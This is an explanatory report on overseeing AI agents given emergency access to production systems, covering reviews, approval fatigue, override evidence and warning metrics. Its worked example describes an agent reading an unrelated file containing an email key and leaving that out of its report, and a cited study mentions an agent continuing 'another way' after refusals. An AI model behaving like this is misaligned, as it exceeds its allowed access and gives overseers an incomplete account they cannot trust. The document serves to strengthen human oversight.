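Reviewing by risk seems better because it takes only eight hours more and puts most of the time where a mistake would do the most harm. The company should write the criteria in advance, and the agent must not rate the risk of its own changes. Changes that are hard to undo, weaken security or touch personal data should get a full review. So should any session in which the access system blocked a command or the agent's description of its work doesn't match the log.

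The six random reviews are meant to catch problems that the ranking misses. If three of the 64 lower-risk changes each month had serious problems, a random six would include at least one of them about 26% of the time. Over six months, the chance of finding at least one rises above 80%. That is slow, but without the random reviews the company might never learn that its ranking was wrong.

A company could also block new emergency access until its overdue reviews are finished. This gives people a strong reason to finish them, but it could force them to do so during an emergency. If the shop's checkout failed while one review was overdue, finishing the review first would take 45 minutes and cost $22,500 in sales. The engineer would more likely click through the review without reading it.

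Blocking doesn't add reviewers, either. If staff have 20 hours a month for reviews, they can finish 26 full reviews. With 80 changes a month, the backlog would grow by more than 50 a month and the block would never lift.

A milder version would work better. When reviews are overdue, the agent loses its permission to act without approval, and each of its changes needs a second approver. People keep their own break-glass access, so the company can still deal with an outage, but the agent can't keep making changes that nobody has time to review.

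### A review of the pool repair

The owner of the shop's checkout service, who had no part in the repair, starts the review at 10:00. He collects the log of the agent's actions from the 02:10 alert until the agent's write access ended at 02:41. It contains 47 reads and one write. The agent wrote in its report that it had examined only the checkout and its database, found the 01:55 change, restored the pool and confirmed the recovery.

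A second model has read the log first and flagged one entry. At 02:24, while waiting for the engineer to answer, the agent opened the settings file of the shop's newsletter service. The newsletter has no connection to the checkout, and the file contained a working key for the shop's email provider.

The completed review looks like this:

| Question | Finding | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Was there an emergency? | Yes. The checkout was down, at a cost of $500 a minute | The 02:10 alert |
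| Was the access necessary and narrow? | The write access was: one setting, for nine of the 15 minutes allowed. The read access was too wide | Access log |
| Did every action serve the repair? | No. One of the 48 had nothing to do with the fault, and the agent's account omitted it | Command log |
| Did the repair work? | Yes. Orders are back to normal, and a restarted server loaded the new value | Telemetry and the engineer's test |
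| What should the shop undo or make permanent? | Keep the pool at 200 and correct the source. Replace the email key and end the agent's access to the newsletter files | Deployment record |
| Who accepts the result? | The service owner, by name, at 10:45. The security team owns the follow-up on the key | Signed review |

The deployment record shows that the pool size of 20 reached production in a scheduled release. The colleague who prepared the release tells the service owner that 20 was a typo for 200, so the source needs correcting. The service owner also asks the engineer what she checked before approving the fix. She had opened the record of the 01:55 change and compared the two values, which was enough for a change that the agent could undo in a minute.

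Nobody can establish why the agent opened the newsletter file. It may have been looking for another service that was using up database connections, which would have been reasonable. But its account was still wrong, and the service owner records the read as unexplained instead of asking a new run of the agent for a reason.

The email provider's log shows no unusual use of the key. The security team replaces the key anyway, because the agent's log now contains a copy that anyone with access to that log could use.

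A reviewer who read only the emergency session's log would have missed all this, because the agent opened the file eight minutes before it received write access. A log that records only changed values, such as the change log in SAP's firefighter reports, wouldn't include the entry either.

The service owner accepts the change to the pool because rejecting it would mean setting the pool back to 20 and taking the checkout down again. He is not satisfied with everything the agent did, so the review form should let him object to the agent's conduct separately. He does so, and requires a second approver for the agent's changes until the shop has narrowed the agent's read access. He leaves the record open until the corrected source is live and the payments team has compared the night's orders and payments.

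## How the emergency route becomes routine

The shop's checkout was working again 23 minutes after it failed. The 45-minute review, the new email key and the correction to the source came later, and people who had slept through the outage did most of that work. The next time someone at the shop wants a change quickly, they will probably remember how fast the repair was more than the work that followed.

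A normal change at the shop waits up to a week for the board, while an emergency change goes live in minutes. The person who picks the emergency route benefits immediately, but the extra work comes later and falls to someone else, such as the reviewer or whoever is on call when an untested change breaks.

Most emergency changes also turn out fine, so people come to see them as safe. Suppose each one has a 2% chance of causing another fault. A team could make 34 of them and still have an even chance of causing no new faults. At 12 a month, that is almost three months with no sign of the risk. At 80 a month, with the same 2% risk, the changes would cause a new fault about every 19 days.

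### Override access in hospitals

Some of the best evidence on how people use emergency access comes from hospitals. A doctor may urgently need the record of a patient they don't normally treat, so many record systems let staff override access restrictions if they give a reason.

Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, analysed the access logs of a Norwegian hospital system that relied heavily on such overrides. Staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. The log was too large to audit for misuse, especially since many of the stated reasons came from a fixed list or explained nothing. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study, possibly the same one, in which staff had opened about half of 100,000 patient records by authorising themselves.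 About 45% of users had done so.

The informative reasons, though, showed Rostad and Edsberg what staff needed that normal access didn't provide, and so how the hospital could make some overrides unnecessary.

Overrides can also be rare and still mostly unnecessary. In Australia's national health record system, patients can restrict who sees their records, and a clinic can override the restriction when there is a serious threat to someone's health or safety. The Australian National Audit Office's *Implementation of the My Health Record System* found that overrides rose from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. Some of that rise probably came from the system's growth after it began including people unless they opted out. But only 8.2% of the overrides opened a record that the patient had restricted, so ordinary access would presumably have worked for the rest.

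Those overrides were about 0.1% of all uses of the system, a percentage that would not have worried anyone looking at it. The agency in charge asked for a written explanation of every override. Some providers never replied, and some replies pointed to a possible breach of the law. By the time of the audit, neither the agency nor the providers had reported any of these cases to the privacy regulator.

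That regulator, the Office of the Australian Information Commissioner (OAIC), later surveyed 150 medical clinics and 150 pharmacies that, according to the national logs, had used the override in 2022. *Handling of personal information* reports that 65% of respondents said their organisation had not used the override. Only 28% recorded each use, and fewer than 13% reviewed their access logs. Of the 89 with a written policy on keeping such records, almost half kept none.

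More than 63% gave no reason for using the override that met the legal test for an emergency. That figure probably includes many who thought the question didn't apply to them. Others said the patient had consented, which may make the access lawful but doesn't make it an emergency.

Staff may override controls for reasons other than carelessness. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on automated medicine cabinets, covers overrides that let nurses take a drug before a pharmacist has checked the order. Several studies found that nurses often used overrides when the need wasn't urgent. Suggested causes included queues at the cabinet and confusion about when overrides were allowed. One suggested remedy was for doctors to write prescriptions sooner.

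### Firefighter IDs for daily work

Companies that run SAP have the same problem with firefighter IDs. SAP designed them for emergencies, as stated in the title of its support note *EAM is designed to track usage of users for emergency tasks*. A guide on SAP Community Network classes daily business tasks as inappropriate use, but it allows support staff to use a firefighter ID every day because the session ties their work to a service call that an auditor can trace.

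That is a reasonable purpose, and allowing it gives a company better records of its support work, but it also makes the emergency sessions much harder to find among the others. SAPinsider's *Putting Out Fires* describes companies with so many firefighter logs that some go unchecked for weeks or months. That description is a consultancy's unmeasured impression, but it is consistent with the Indian conglomerate's count of more than 5,000 sessions a month.

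Under the IIA's sample audit programme, internal auditors test for overuse by picking some emergency changes and checking whether each one met the company's definition of a genuine emergency. The same test would have exposed the unnecessary overrides in Australia, however small their share of the total.

### What agents add

A person who makes an emergency change at 03:00 has to get out of bed and may have to phone a manager. Someone who does this three times in a week will probably feel awkward about asking again. An agent can make its tenth request as easily as its first, at any hour.

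Suppose the shop lets its agent make more kinds of repairs, and the service that tracks stock develops a memory leak, a fault that gradually uses up a program's memory. About twice a day, the agent asks to restart the service, and whoever is on call approves. Each restart takes the checkout down for 30 seconds, which costs $250. Finding and fixing the leak would take an engineer a week and cost, say, $8,000.

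No single restart justifies the repair, but 32 restarts cost as much as the repair, and the agent reaches that number in 16 days. An engineer who had to get up, find the fault and restart the service by hand would soon insist on fixing the leak. An engineer who only has to tap Approve has less reason to insist, and one whom the agent never asks for approval has none, so the fault can last for months.

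Agents can also produce more requests than people can consider. NeuBird, which sells an incident-response agent, told Stevens (2026, *AI agents take over incident command as alerts grow*) that some customers were getting millions of alerts a day when they signed up, while the teams handling them had stayed the same size or shrunk. NeuBird has an interest in describing the problem this way, but even if only one alert in 100,000 led to an approval request, a million alerts a day would mean 300 requests a month.

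People soon stop reading requests that arrive at that rate, a problem Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls approval fatigue. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the coding agent's permission prompts. Most of those prompts are probably for harmless commands, so the figure alone is weak evidence of fatigue.

A test with dangerous commands is more informative. Hyrax, a software vendor that summarised Anthropic's results, reports that people stopped 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They stopped about 17% early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated classifier stopped 89% of the same commands. Anthropic published the results to justify making automated review the default, so it had a reason to emphasise them.

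If the shop's approver also missed 95% of wrong fixes, waiting for approval would prevent very little damage. For the database restart that could do $40,000 of damage, acting at once would cost less than waiting until the error rate reached 75%, up from 13%. The test covered coding sessions, not outages, and a person who gets one request a month will presumably read it. Someone who approves a restart twice a day is more like the people in the test.

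People can still refuse when a request gives them something to evaluate. Hyrax also reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the agent's plans. Plans arrive less often than command prompts and describe what the agent intends to do, so the shop's approvers might do better with one request for a whole repair than with one for each command.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 20.6% approved by default and 33.6% had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% checked more carefully when a request involved writing, deleting or gaining extra privileges. These figures are self-reported, so the real ones are probably worse.

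Refusing can also take more effort than approving. Another interviewee turned down several requests from an agent that was debugging a program. The agent stopped requesting approval and continued another way, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still complying with the refusals.

Some users stop reviewing the agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 incident reports and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of the incidents. In 80 of those, the agent's actions were approved automatically. In 31, the approval prompt showed the command but didn't make clear how it would affect the user's files.

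### Does repeated approval show that a fix is safe?

Microsoft advises letting an agent act alone on the patterns "you're always approving", which may be a sound way to learn from experience. Companies create many standard changes in much the same way.

Some evidence suggests that people learn when to trust an agent. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, an Anthropic study found that new Claude Code users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users did so more often. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* adds that experienced users also interrupted more often when something looked unusual, although The Decoder describes that increase as small. Someone who approves less but interrupts more may just be using their attention better.

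But a team may also be approving out of habit, and Microsoft's rule would then turn those inattentive approvals into standing permission. Salerno and colleagues warn tool makers against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue or a deadline. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users admitted to choosing "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that such choices reduce fatigue but silently widen what the agent is trusted to do.

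A run of approvals doesn't show which of these explanations is correct. Suppose one agent is wrong 1% of the time and its approver catches 80% of the errors. The chance of 20 approvals in a row is 0.992²⁰, or 85%. If another agent is wrong 10% of the time and its approver catches only 5% of the errors, the chance is 0.995²⁰, or 90%. Only the first agent might deserve more autonomy, but the two approval records would probably look the same.

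The best way to tell whether an approver catches errors is to test them with deliberately wrong requests. The shop could mix ten into a month of real requests, set up so that approving them changes nothing. An approver who catches 80% of errors would refuse about eight, while one who catches 5% would most likely refuse none. Staff should know that the shop runs such tests, and the shop shouldn't run them during an outage, when each minute spent reading an extra request costs $500.

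The organization can also check whether approvers open the linked records and how long they take to decide. Someone who approves a request two seconds after it arrives has not reviewed it, but someone who takes longer may have been reading the records or may have been delayed by something else.

When an attentive approver has approved the same restart 20 times in four weeks, the team has decent evidence that restarting is safe and equally good evidence that something is wrong with the service. Before making any repeated fix autonomous, the team should open a ticket to repair the cause and assign the ticket an owner.

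A company might instead have people write rules in advance, so that it doesn't rely on habit. Yan (2026) tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* with 113 people who had no software background. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

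The rules cut the number of prompts from 18 to about 11, but the group that used them blocked a share of overreaching actions 20 percentage points lower than the group that approved every action separately. People using the rules set 114 of their 140 rules to "ask", which left most decisions for later. They approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in their group.

These were everyday tasks, and engineers may do better with systems they know. Still, people weren't more careful when they saw fewer prompts. A company that had turned those 133 approvals into permanent permissions would have kept allowing what people had approved by mistake.

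### Measures that give early warning

Suppose that in month 1 the shop makes 300 changes, of which 12 are emergencies. By month 7 it makes 400, of which 80 are emergencies, and 60 of those are the restart of the stock service. Five measures would show the shop what is happening. The figures here are invented:

| Measure | Month 1 | Month 7 | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency share, meaning emergency changes as a percentage of all changes | 4% | 20% | It falls if staff relabel emergencies or make more normal changes |
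| Repeats of the most common cause | 2 of 12 | 60 of 80 | One fault can appear under several descriptions |
| Median time from fix to review | 1 day | 9 days | Reviewers can meet a deadline by reading less |
| Temporary access with no matching incident | 0 | 6 | An agent that can open incidents can always produce a match |
| Share of the agent's requests that people refuse | 17% | 1% | A low rate could mean good proposals or inattentive approvers |

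An organization can measure repeats by counting how often the agent ran the same command on the same service. Temporary access should count as matched when it corresponds to an alert that the monitoring system raised.

The measures are more useful together. Here, the on-call engineers are approving the same restart twice a day and reviews are more than a week late, so inattention is the likelier explanation for the 1% refusal rate. The same rate would be good news if every fault were new and every repair lasted.

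The IIA lists the percentage of emergency changes among its common metrics but sets no target for it. It suggests keeping unplanned work to about 5% of staff time or less, but that figure is less useful when agents do the repairs. If an engineer takes two minutes to approve each restart, all 60 take two hours a month, which is well under 5% of even one engineer's time.

### Sixty restarts of one service

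The emergency share has reached 20%, and the shop's managers want it back near 4%. They could approve the restart in advance as a standard change or have an engineer repair the leak.

| | Emergency changes | All changes | Emergency share | Restarts a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 12 | 300 | 4% | 0 |
| Month 7 | 80 | 400 | 20% | 60 |
| After relabelling the restart | 20 | 400 | 5% | 60 |
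| After repairing the leak | 20 | 340 | 5.9% | 0 |

Relabelling lowers the emergency share slightly more than repairing the leak does, because the repair removes 60 changes from the total as well as from the emergencies. But relabelling leaves the leak in place, and the restarts still cost the shop $15,000 a month. A manager whose bonus depended on the emergency share would have a reason not to repair the leak.

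The percentage can also fall because the shop makes more normal changes. If its 320 normal changes doubled to 640, the same 80 emergencies would be 11% of the total instead of 20%. Agents that write code could easily cause such an increase, so the shop should report the number of emergencies and the number of repeats along with the percentage.

The restarts also distract from a rise in other emergencies, from 12 to 20 in month 7. Those emergencies rose by two-thirds, while normal changes rose by only a ninth, from 288 to 320. Somebody should sample the 20 and check whether they were genuine.

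Relabelling is sometimes legitimate, because restarting one service may well qualify as a standard change. It would also save the shop 45 hours of full reviews a month. While an engineer looks for the leak, approving restarts in advance is better than waking someone twice a day to approve them. But the advance approval should expire after, say, 30 days, and the shop should keep counting the restarts.

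### Faster approval, caps and allowances

Repairing the leak fixes only one fault. To keep the emergency route from becoming the routine way to fix later faults, the shop can make the normal route faster or limit use of the emergency route.

A faster normal route removes the main reason for avoiding it. If a colleague and automated tests could approve a normal change within two hours, people would have little reason to call a change an emergency when it could wait until the afternoon. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis, similarly concludes that normal access in hospitals should fit the way staff provide care. The shop would have to pay for the tests and keep a reviewer available every day, and a checkout outage would still need the emergency route.

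A cap on repeats catches lasting faults earlier. The shop could require a person to look for the cause after the third restart of the same service within seven days. For the stock service, the cap would take effect on the second day, when the restarts had cost $750. An engineer would spend some time investigating faults that would have stopped by themselves.

The cap becomes dangerous if it blocks the fourth restart. If the stock service fails at 03:00 on a Saturday and takes the checkout down with it, a restart would cost the shop $250. With the restart blocked, the shop loses $6,000 if an engineer answers in 12 minutes and $60,000 if nobody answers for two hours. The 2009 thesis makes the same point about hospitals, where staff must be able to bypass access controls in a crisis because getting the information matters more than privacy.

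For a restart, reaching the cap should trigger a human review without stopping the repair. The agent restarts the service, and the access system opens a ticket that a named engineer must handle the next working day. A hard stop makes more sense for a repair that could do lasting damage. An agent trying to restore a database from a backup for the second time in a night should have to wait for a person, because each attempt could lose more orders.

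A monthly allowance has a worse form of the same weakness, because unrelated faults use it up. With an allowance of 20 emergency changes, the shop would run out on day 8 of month 7, mostly because of the restarts. If the checkout then failed on day 20 with a fault the agent had never seen, the agent would have no emergency changes left to fix it. Staff would also have a reason to combine several changes in one record, which makes each change harder to check and undo.

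The allowance would work better if using it up delayed other work. After 20 emergencies in a month, the team could postpone new features and spend the next week fixing the problem that causes the most repeat emergencies. Customers would wait longer for the features, but nobody would lose emergency access during an outage.

The shop could also suspend the agent's autonomy and have a person approve every repair. This is the right response when the agent has been making bad repairs, but a poor one when its repairs are repeatedly good, because it sends 60 restart requests a month back to people who had stopped reading them. If the service is already down, waiting for approval also prolongs the outage. The shop should suspend autonomy only for the type of repair causing concern, and let the agent keep making other repairs without approval if they have worked and lasted.
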